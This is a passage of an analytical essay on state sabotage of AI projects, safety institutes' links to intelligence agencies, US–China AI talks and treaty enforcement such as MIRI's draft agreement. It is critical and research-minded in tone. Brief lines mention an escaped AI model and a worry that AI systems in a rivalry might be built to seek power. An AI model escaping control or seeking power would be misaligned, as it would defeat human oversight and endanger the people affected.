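China is not on UKTN's list. It signed the declaration on AI safety at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and in February 2025 several Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Beijing has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The members of the existing network are mostly American allies or partners, and Canada, for example, would probably stay even if the United States were preparing to hack Chinese developers. The greater loss would be cooperation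 with China, which has hardly begun.

### Ties to defence and intelligence

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, and with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI. The institute already had links to the intelligence agencies, having grown out of a task force whose advisory board in 2023 included the director of GCHQ.

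The Commerce Department renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025, also dropping "safety" from its title. CAISI's mandate covers the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, possible back doors in adversary systems, and work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. Since November 2024, the institute has led a task force on testing AI for national security, whose members include the NSA.

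Looking for back doors in Chinese models is a defensive task when Americans use those models. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and DeepSeek cannot tell which NSA offices read CAISI's work. Even a simple ranking could serve both defense and offense. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. That estimate might reassure officials who feared a Chinese lead, but officials who already wanted to sabotage DeepSeek could use it to judge how much time they had.

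There appears to be no public evidence that any government has used an institute's findings in an offensive operation, although such an operation would be secret. Neither the British nor the American institute appears to have published a rule against offensive use of its findings, though their detailed agreements with developers, which are mostly confidential, may contain such a rule.

### How trust could erode

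A partner can become more cautious without proof of offensive use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign institute gains 10 by sharing a working attack, because other institutes help it find a defence, but would lose 200 if a partner's hackers turned the attack on its own country's companies. If p is the chance of such misuse, sharing has an expected value of 10 − 200p, so the institute should stop sharing once it puts p above 5%. It cannot measure p directly, and would have to judge from the partner's legal mandate, its staff and its government's general behaviour.

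The table sets out how the damage could spread from one suspicious partner to the developers.

| Step | What it would look like | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| A partner suspects offensive use | It asks who else reads the results | Not publicly, among network members |
| It shares less | It sends scores but no working attacks | Not known to have happened for this reason |
| It tests less candidly | It chooses harmless subjects or leaves out its worst results | Not known, and outsiders could easily miss it |
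| Companies withhold access | They offer only released models, or refuse to turn safeguards off | Companies have withheld early access, but not for this reason as far as is known |

The evidence for the last step is an April 2024 Politico report that most leading developers had not given the British institute models to test before release. They had commercial reasons to refuse, including worry about delays and leaks. The report shows that access is easy to lose, but not that security ties put it at risk.

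German intelligence offers a better example of misuse reducing what a partner shares. In spring 2015, German press reports and a parliamentary inquiry revealed that the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had accepted search terms from the NSA that included European targets. BND staff had noticed improper terms years earlier, but the service went on sharing. It stopped passing on internet data from its listening station at Bad Aibling only in May 2015, after the disclosure, because the NSA would not explain each request. German media reported in January 2016 that the exchange had resumed. Exposure of the misuse interrupted cooperation for only some months, but the two services had decades of joint work to fall back on, while the AI institutes have had a few years.

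### Eavesdropping on Iraq through UN inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no spies or aircraft of its own. Governments lent it staff and equipment, and the United States supplied pictures from U-2 spy planes. Without this help, the inspectors would have found much less.

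In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the inspections as cover for three years. The Americans had hidden listening equipment in the system that carried pictures from the inspectors' remote cameras, and intercepted Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM, the UN agency. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and UNSCOM never returned.

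The spying was only one cause of the breakdown. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors since 1991 and had stopped cooperating some weeks before the bombing, when the Post had not yet published its account. But the disclosure supported Iraq's old complaint that the inspectors were spies, and it weakened UNSCOM's standing with governments that already disliked the policy towards Iraq. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give the inspectors intelligence but not to receive any from them.

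Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. American intelligence agencies had relied heavily on them and had few good sources inside the country while they were gone, which helps explain the agencies' mistaken estimate of October 2002. A government that uses a safety institute for espionage might likewise learn more for a few years and then lose its best source of information on a rival's projects. The comparison is imperfect, because Iraq had accepted inspections under duress and had strong reasons to want them ended. AI institutes mostly work with willing partners, who have less reason to look for an excuse to leave but can leave more easily.

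### NIST and the Dual_EC standard

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has lost trust before through its work with the NSA. Encryption needs numbers that an attacker cannot predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods of generating them. The NSA had promoted one of these methods, Dual_EC.

Dual_EC used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever had chosen the points could know a secret number d for which P = dQ. The generator produced its output from a multiple of Q and its next internal state from the same multiple of P. Anyone who knew d could therefore calculate the next state from the output and predict every later number, while the output would look normal to everyone else.

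In September 2013 The New York Times, drawing on documents from Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had planted a weakness in the standard. NIST advised against using Dual_EC within days and later withdrew it. Nobody outside the agency has proved that it knew d. But in 2012 hackers exploited the design in Juniper Networks' firewalls, which used Dual_EC with a different Q. They secretly replaced that Q with their own, which let them decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper did not disclose the tampering until December 2015.

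An outside review in 2014 urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself. American allies had lost trust too. In 2017 Reuters reported that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel were resisting two new NSA encryption methods, Simon and Speck, at the International Organization for Standardization, and that several cited Dual_EC. The organization dropped them in 2018, although nobody had shown that either contained a back door.

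NIST recovered fairly well. In 2016 it opened a public competition for encryption that could resist quantum computers, and researchers from many countries submitted designs and attacked each other's. It published the first standards from the competition in 2024. Cryptographers could check the designs on paper, so they had less need to trust NIST. Foreign institutes cannot check CAISI's claims about an unreleased American model in this way unless its developer gives them the model too.

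### The CIA's sham vaccinations

While searching for Osama bin Laden in 2011, the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad. The agency hoped to obtain DNA from children in the compound where it suspected bin Laden was living. The Guardian exposed the CIA's role that July, and the Taliban used the story to discredit vaccinators in general.

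*In Vaccines We Trust?*, a 2022 paper by the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, measured the effect by comparing children born before and after the disclosure in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. The economists expected the Taliban's message to be more persuasive where that support was higher. Vaccination rates fell by 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of additional support. The method can't detect a fall that was the same in every district, or separate the effect of the CIA's ruse from that of the propaganda that followed. Still, this is much firmer evidence than there is for the other two cases.

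The effect on disease is harder to establish. Pakistan recorded 198 polio cases in 2011, 58 in 2012 and 306 in 2014. In June 2012 a militant commander banned polio vaccination in North Waziristan, though he gave American drone strikes as his reason. Gunmen killed several vaccinators that December. Pakistan also ordered Save the Children's foreign staff to leave the country over alleged links to Afridi, which the charity denied.

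In 2014 the White House told American public health deans that the CIA had stopped using vaccination programmes in its operations. By then one such operation had harmed vaccinators who had nothing to do with it. An AI institute in Singapore or Kenya could suffer similarly if developers learned that an American or British one had passed their secrets to hackers. Developers would probably react less broadly than frightened parents, because they have lawyers and can ask for written guarantees, but they would also have more to withhold.

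### The case for close security ties

Supporters of the institutes' security ties can reply that an institute without them would know too little to be useful. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon requires knowledge that governments keep secret. Intelligence agencies also know how skilled hackers work, and can lend staff who have security clearances. Ministers may pay more attention to a warning about an attack on the power grid than to one about AI in general. A security institute with access will probably do more for safety than a safety institute that nobody consults.

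Four members of the network, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, also have long experience of sharing secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, whose origins date to the 1940s. Under the usual rule of originator control, an agency may not pass on another's secret without permission. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which also carries out offensive operations, yet companies ask the centre for help after attacks. This is good evidence that a defensive body can keep its partners' trust inside such an agency.

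These arguments support ties with security agencies more than they support offensive use. Originator control limits who sees a finding, but it depends on partners trusting each other to honor it, and six of the ten network members are outside the Five Eyes. An institute could receive classified advice from intelligence agencies and still send them nothing about its partners' flaws, much as Blix wanted for Iraq. This would give up some intelligence but keep most of the access and influence that supporters value.

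Technical methods might also help. According to NIST's list of CAISI updates, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to answer questions about sensitive data without handing the data over. If such methods worked well for testing models, an institute would hold fewer secrets that anybody could misuse. But it would still learn the test results, and a weakness is often dangerous once somebody knows where to look.

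### The American–Chinese channel

China is outside the network, so it and the United States have to share warnings directly. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the AI talks at that round of trade negotiations the first under the two countries' trade mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

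Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel at their Washington summit that week (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), and they also established a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue (see the two statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

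In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would give China some of what the network's members already share. The two governments could begin with methods, which are the least dangerous thing to exchange because sharing them need not reveal flaws in any particular model.

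The meetings that month took place amid new disputes. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, and Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But no written statement from the meeting contains that agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

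The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November. No public report appears to confirm that it did. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Public statements also do not identify who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require companies to report serious incidents domestically and then agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that technical staff might work through existing safety institutions, and thought the channel's durability would depend on how it protected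 sensitive information (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

CAISI has the technical knowledge for that job, but Beijing would find it an awkward choice because its mandate includes working with intelligence agencies. A Chinese official who reported an escaped model might have to explain which safeguards had failed and which machines the model had reached. If the official suspected that American hackers would read the report, the safest course would be to say nothing until Chinese engineers had repaired the damage. By then, the warning might be too late to help anyone else.

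## Is sabotage more defensible as enforcement of an agreement?

The United States and China might trust each other's warnings more if both had agreed to give up the most dangerous AI work and attacked only projects that broke the agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind in TIME magazine in March 2023. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he thought that was far too little.

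In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. They would lower the cap as training methods improved and exempt no one, not even their own militaries. Countries would make agreements to keep the work from moving abroad, and would track every AI chip sold. If intelligence showed that "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", he wrote, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated", and "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

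The airstrike would therefore enforce a ban that the attackers also obey, which is its main advantage over MAIM and over any American plan to stop only China.

But the country in Yudkowsky's example never joined the ban. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Yudkowsky was proposing to attack countries whether or not they had signed up. Under the law of treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Members can consent in advance to enforcement against themselves, but they cannot consent for a non-member.

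### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

Later in 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set out a moratorium as a treaty, borrowing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI was still promoting it in May 2026, when it released a short *Summary*. The drafters accept, however, that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

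The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 already took about four times the upper limit.

The draft agreement would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need two years to reach the upper limit. At a more realistic half speed, they would need four years, but they could pass the lower limit in about two weeks. The rule would therefore do little to prevent unapproved runs between the two limits.

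More controversially, the drafters would restrict research into better training methods. They cite an estimate that such methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what now takes about 240 times as much.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and a technical body would track chips and monitor their use. A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order an inspection, demand that the member give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members would first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions,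 visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

### Acting alone and acting under the agreement

| | A state acting alone | A state acting under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the red line? | The attacker, perhaps without announcing it | The members, as a published limit on computation and chips |
| Who judges the evidence? | The attacker's own agencies | The Council if there is time, otherwise the attacker |
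| What warning does the target get? | Whatever the attacker chooses to give | A complaint and milder penalties, except in an emergency |
| Who else may act? | Any state that feels threatened, by its own standard | Any member, by the common standard |
| How does it end? | When the attacker is satisfied or the target hits back | When the technical body certifies that the work has stopped, the target gives up its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed |

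The common red line is the biggest improvement. The drafters treat any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to prove how much computation took place but not the developer's motives. Other governments can check that evidence more easily. The rule would also treat a company that trained an oversized model for medical research the same as a reckless one.

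The agreement would do less to restrain the attacker. Any member could launch a Protective Action on what it considered "credible evidence", and the Council would review the action only afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, it probably could not condemn an American attack without American consent. The website for If Anyone Builds It, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, has an earlier version, *Article XII*, in which the Council also reports its review to a conference of all the members. Such a report might at least have embarrassed a government that acted on weak evidence. In an emergency, then, enforcement under the current draft would be close to unilateral sabotage, though under a rule the members had agreed to.

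The members also promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, apparently even when the target is their own data centre. A government that had already broken the agreement's main rule would be unlikely to keep that promise.

Requiring approval before an attack would prevent some abuse, but it would let a Council member protect itself or a friend by refusing. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem for inspections. When one member demands a "challenge inspection" of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. MIRI modelled its inspections on the Convention's but requires the consent of the whole Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. To make up for this, the draft gives both countries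 all the technical body's information and leaves them free to use their own spies and satellites. A better voting rule might not change much, since no country requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

### An undeclared cluster

Suppose state C, which never joined the agreement, secretly installs 5,000 H100s in a warehouse, and an American agency notices the power they draw.

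If the United States acts alone, it can send hackers in that week. C sees its machines fail and may not learn what it was supposed to stop doing, so it moves the remaining chips and guards them better. China, which has not seen the evidence, has to guess whether the Americans are removing a danger or a competitor, and it might help C rebuild. If the agency was wrong and the warehouse only ran a weather service, no one outside Washington could have pointed out the mistake.

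Under the agreement, the Americans would take their evidence to the Council, and China could check it against its own. The Council could ask C for an explanation, but C would not have to answer, because the five-day deadline binds only members. The members could then stop selling C chips and offer to let it keep the ones it has if it joins and accepts inspection. If C refused and a member attacked, the attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, so C would know how to end the attack. C's allies outside the agreement could still retaliate, since they would not have promised anything.

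At half speed, C's cluster would pass the upper limit in less than five days. A member could call that an emergency and skip the milder steps. But a training run 100 times as large as the limit, nearer the scale of frontier models, would take the same cluster more than 15 months. The drafters guess that if the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up. The coalition would probably have time for sanctions and talks, unless C had found a much more efficient method or had other clusters that nobody had noticed. The low limit is useful because it lets the coalition start early, but it would be dangerous if governments treated every breach as a reason to bomb.

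### What nuclear enforcement has achieved

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites but cannot force a state to comply. Its 35-member board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. A decision to do so needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto it.

The IAEA board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993 and again in 2003, after the country announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council imposed sanctions when North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and tightened them over the next eleven years, but North Korea kept its weapons. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. MIRI's drafters cite North Korea to show that a state which leaves a treaty can still face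 penalties. Their own withdrawal clause is stricter, requiring a departing member to give up or disable its large clusters during a 12-month notice period, but a state determined to leave could ignore that requirement too.

Sometimes a state acts before the Council has heard the case. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Council, which took no action.

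With Iran, collective and unilateral enforcement overlapped. The UN Security Council was imposing sanctions during the years Stuxnet was damaging centrifuges. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had surely planned the operation earlier, but the finding gave it a useful argument. Members of an AI agreement might likewise use it to justify attacks they would have made anyway.

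The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a way round the Security Council veto. Once a party complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could block only continued relief. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could make trade penalties automatic in the same way, but few governments would want to make airstrikes automatic.

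### A violator with a veto

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are permanent members of the Security Council, and all five permanent members have nuclear weapons. A permanent member can veto sanctions or force against itself, and in February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly can condemn a violator, but it cannot impose binding sanctions. If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, the UN would probably do nothing, and MIRI's Executive Council couldn't act either. Other states would have to decide for themselves whether to cut off trade, sabotage the project or risk war.

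In MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), David Abecassis compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as that of the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. He thinks some powerful people believe too firmly in the rewards of superintelligence for deterrence to be enough, so the coalition would have to make superintelligence impossible to build. The comparison explains why enemies might cooperate, but it fits less well when the cheat is one of the coalition's two founders, because the Allies' enemy was outside their alliance. Abecassis concedes that superintelligence is not an external threat in the way a hostile state is.

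Whether a strike on a nuclear power's AI project could be worth the risk depends mainly on how dangerous the project is. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a figure MIRI's drafters attribute to many experts, and a strike would halve that chance. The strike would then prevent an expected loss of 5% of humanity. If a nuclear war would kill a quarter of humanity, the strike would save lives on average only if its chance of starting such a war was below 20%. If the project's chance of killing everyone was instead 1%, the chance of war would have to be below 2%. These illustrative calculations count only people alive today and leave out any slower way of stopping the project. An agreement would settle which rule the violator had broken, but the governments deciding whether to attack might still differ by a factor of ten on how much risk of war to accept.

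In a post on the forum LessWrong, eva b argues that middle powers should form their own coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Such a coalition would not depend on the superpowers, the two most likely violators, to police themselves. But the United States could pressure members one at a time by threatening their trade or military protection until some left.

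### Controlling chips before anyone needs bombs

Some middle powers have a different kind of leverage, over the supply of advanced chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

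*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, contains a similar plan. Countries that make advanced chips would agree on limits, and the chips would report their use to a new international agency. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the best hardware. Such export controls would have made C's cluster harder to build. They would be less effective against China, which makes its own AI chips, and they would not affect chips a country already has.

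MIRI prefers early red lines, at chip manufacture or the concentration of computing power, which would also give other states more time to respond. The treaty's drafters considered scrapping existing AI chips and the industry that supplies them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep both so that people could keep using current AI systems, and accepted that a country that cheated could then move much faster. A stricter hardware ban would need less force to uphold, but everyone would lose more of the technology's benefits.

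### Joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" in a single sentence. They present verification as the cooperative counterpart to espionage and the off-switch as the counterpart to sabotage, but do not explain how the switch would work or who could activate it.

If every state had to approve sabotage against a violator, the violator could refuse. A jointly controlled emergency tool for shutting down AI projects would have the same weakness. If any one state could use the tool alone, it could threaten to shut down another's AI industry during a trade dispute. A compromise would be to give the United States, China and a neutral body one key each and require any two keys to use the tool. Neither power could then use it or block its use alone, though both would have to trust the neutral body.

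MIRI's drafters describe two versions of an off switch but include neither in their draft. In one, the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. In the other, new chips would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Unlike a permanent shutdown, a mistake with the licences could be reversed. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also uses "Off Switch" more broadly, to mean all the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting AI internationally.

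A switch that the chips' owner has accepted is easier to defend than secret sabotage, because the owner knows about it and can negotiate the conditions for its use. But it would be useless against C, which would be very unlikely to install one on smuggled chips.

### Could inspectors verify an agreement?

Every form of enforcement depends on finding violations, and the methods for finding them are unfinished. MIRI's drafters want chips that can prove what they are computing without revealing trade secrets. Until such chips exist, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the monitored sites. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters, and members would promise not to conceal sites from them. The drafters also rely on whistleblowers, and members would offer them asylum. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden research,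 few enough to make interviewing them practical.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and reports from staff. Cheating would be harder to hide from several methods than from one. But nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices, so a government that signed a treaty now would have to rely mostly on human inspectors and spies.

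Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think verification and enforcement would make many other kinds of cooperation more likely. If breaking a safety rule leaves a developer worse off than obeying it, careful developers are no longer at a disadvantage. Inspectors can miss some small violations and still achieve this, but they have to catch the large ones before the violator gains much from them.

### Do preparations for sabotage help to bring about a treaty?

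Hendrycks and Khoja call escalation ladders, transparency and verification "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". They argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt that nobody could enforce, so threats of sabotage would come before a treaty.

A treaty with no penalties would probably fail, but it is less clear that governments should prepare the penalties before they have the treaty. MIRI's drafters sketch a staged path in which the United States and China begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to build the capacity for cyberattacks on AI projects during the same years. A government that expects such attacks will be reluctant to hand over a list of its data centres, because the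 list would help a saboteur as much as an inspector.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the time gained through deterrence is less valuable if deterrence undermines cooperation. They also worry that states in a long standoff would want AI systems built to prevail over their rivals, and might encourage those systems to seek power. They are unsure how much difference a standoff would make, since states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway.

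Both sides could cite the history of nuclear arms control. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting them. When the first missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. Four years later the two countries agreed to destroy all their missiles of that class. Hendrycks and Khoja could say that the deployment gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Their critics could answer that it first ended the talks, and that the treaty became possible only under a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

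When countries agreed to destroy missiles, each side could count the other's missiles and watch their destruction. A government could promise to give up its secret tools for cyberattacks on AI projects, but it could not prove that it had kept no copies. Restrictions on chip sales would be easier to trade away in a treaty, because the other side would know when they had ended.

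## What would endorsing sabotage cost the AI safety movement?

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of people who think advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and want to prevent it. Some are researchers at universities and AI companies. Others work for institutes such as MIRI and the Center for AI Safety, for funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), or for campaign groups such as PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Many signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They have never agreed on what governments should do about that risk, and they have no common position on sabotage.

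The movement cannot bring many people out to protest. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. A movement this small depends on allies and officials who are willing to listen, so a bad reputation would do it a lot of harm.

### Who has endorsed sabotage?

The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, has come closest to an outright endorsement. In its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, calls the paper "not a theoretical exercise" but "a call to action", and says policymakers must put the strategy into action. But Hendrycks and his co-authors deny in an appendix that they advocate attacks. Krovi may have been thinking mainly of their advice on chip security and manufacturing,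 though the statement lists deterrence by sabotage first. An official who read both documents could reasonably conclude that the organisation wants the United States to prepare for sabotage.

MIRI doubts that MAIM would deter anyone, though it credits the paper with recognising that states will not "sit idly by" during unrestricted AI development. MIRI's own draft treaty would allow sabotage and military strikes against violators. Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, defends that kind of enforcement, arguing that a strictly enforced treaty "isn't a call for violence" because nobody would use force unless someone violated it.

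Wildeford and Delaney reject MAIM mainly because they don't expect it to work. Safety groups that reject state sabotage on principle are harder to find. PauseAI condemns all violence, but it did so after an attack on one man's home and did not discuss what states may do. CNAS is a national security think tank, so its report is not an endorsement by the safety movement.

### Reactions to the TIME article

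In March 2023, Yudkowsky published an article proposing airstrikes to enforce an AI ban, and a reporter asked about it at a White House press briefing the next day. Readers who already worried about AI were divided. Some admired his frankness or thought any serious treaty needed such a threat. Others disagreed with his view that catastrophe was nearly certain. They thought the chance was far lower and that it was mad to risk nuclear war to prevent it. One predicted that the field would lose credibility with people who cared about safety but also wanted to use AI to improve the world.

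Another critic argued that if China threatened to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI, Washington would refuse, hide its data centres and probably speed up its research. This is a good objection to an ultimatum from one country, but it is weaker against a ban that the threatening powers also obey.

One reader showed the article to four friends who did not work on AI. One thought it made sense to slow AI down drastically, while another favoured safeguards but found the article overwrought. These reactions came from small, unrepresentative groups, so they can't show whether the article helped or harmed the movement with the wider public.

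Yudkowsky soon clarified on Twitter that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to join. But he confirmed that he thought governments should be willing to destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons, even in a nuclear-armed country, and this view had already alarmed his more careful critics.

Three years later, Yudkowsky was still complaining in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that opponents had invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. He had described a state enforcing a ban, and thought his wording made that clear even out of context.

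### Headlines about the CNAS report

The press was no gentler with CNAS in September 2026. The headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) called the idea a "crazy proposal" for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centres. Wilkins sarcastically credited Stokes with a "brilliant idea", and TechRadar joked about blowing up one's rivals. CNAS had recommended an exercise on whether and how to intervene, but the headlines barely reflected that.

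Global Times called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also noted that a founder of CNAS later worked in the White House, and it accused mainstream American media of feeding war fever by largely ignoring the report.

These outlets presented Stokes as a security expert or former official, and none of them blamed AI safety campaigners. The coverage therefore shows how the press treats talk of strikes on data centres, but not what would happen to a safety group that discussed them. A safety group might be received worse, because readers expect a security think tank to discuss military options.

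### Chinese researchers and American advantage

Western and Chinese scientists have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and in Beijing in 2024 they jointly proposed red lines for AI development. If the Western participants endorsed sabotage of Chinese projects, their Chinese colleagues might have trouble justifying further meetings to their own government. This is conjecture, and no Chinese researcher appears to have publicly broken off contact over MAIM or the CNAS report.

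The Cold War offers some reassurance that taking a side need not end contact with scientists in a rival country. American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, although many had worked on weapons aimed at each other's countries. Jerome Wiesner, who had advised the US government on missiles, attended the Moscow meeting in 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser soon afterwards. But a group that claims to work for humanity as a whole has more to lose by taking a side than Wiesner did, because everyone understood his loyalties as a government adviser.

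There is better evidence that talk of sabotage makes people suspect that safety is a cover for national advantage. Global Times and TechRadar both questioned American motives in their coverage of the CNAS report. The CAIS Action Fund makes this suspicion easier by promising, in its statement, both a future that benefits the whole world and continued American leadership. Chinese state media would probably distrust American policy groups anyway, but the statement gives neutral readers a reason to distrust them too.

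### Allies who campaign against war

Some of the movement's newer allies care about AI for different reasons. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought together the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI with teachers, actors, Christian leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. This coalition can reach far more people than the safety groups could alone, but its members did not join to support cyberattacks on China.

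The risk of a quarrel is clearest with groups that oppose the military use of AI. In Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), director Evan Greer accepts that AI may threaten "humanity itself". This helps the safety movement because the group says it has run many prominent campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* (June 2026) describes its signatories as "deeply alarmed" by the militarisation of AI.

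Neither statement discusses sabotage of AI projects, so a split over it is also conjecture. But digital-rights groups have already challenged the government over secret software flaws, which such sabotage would use. In 2014, the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to find out how the government decides which flaws to keep secret. Such groups would be unlikely to welcome an AI safety campaign for the government to keep more of them.

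### Spies and lost influence

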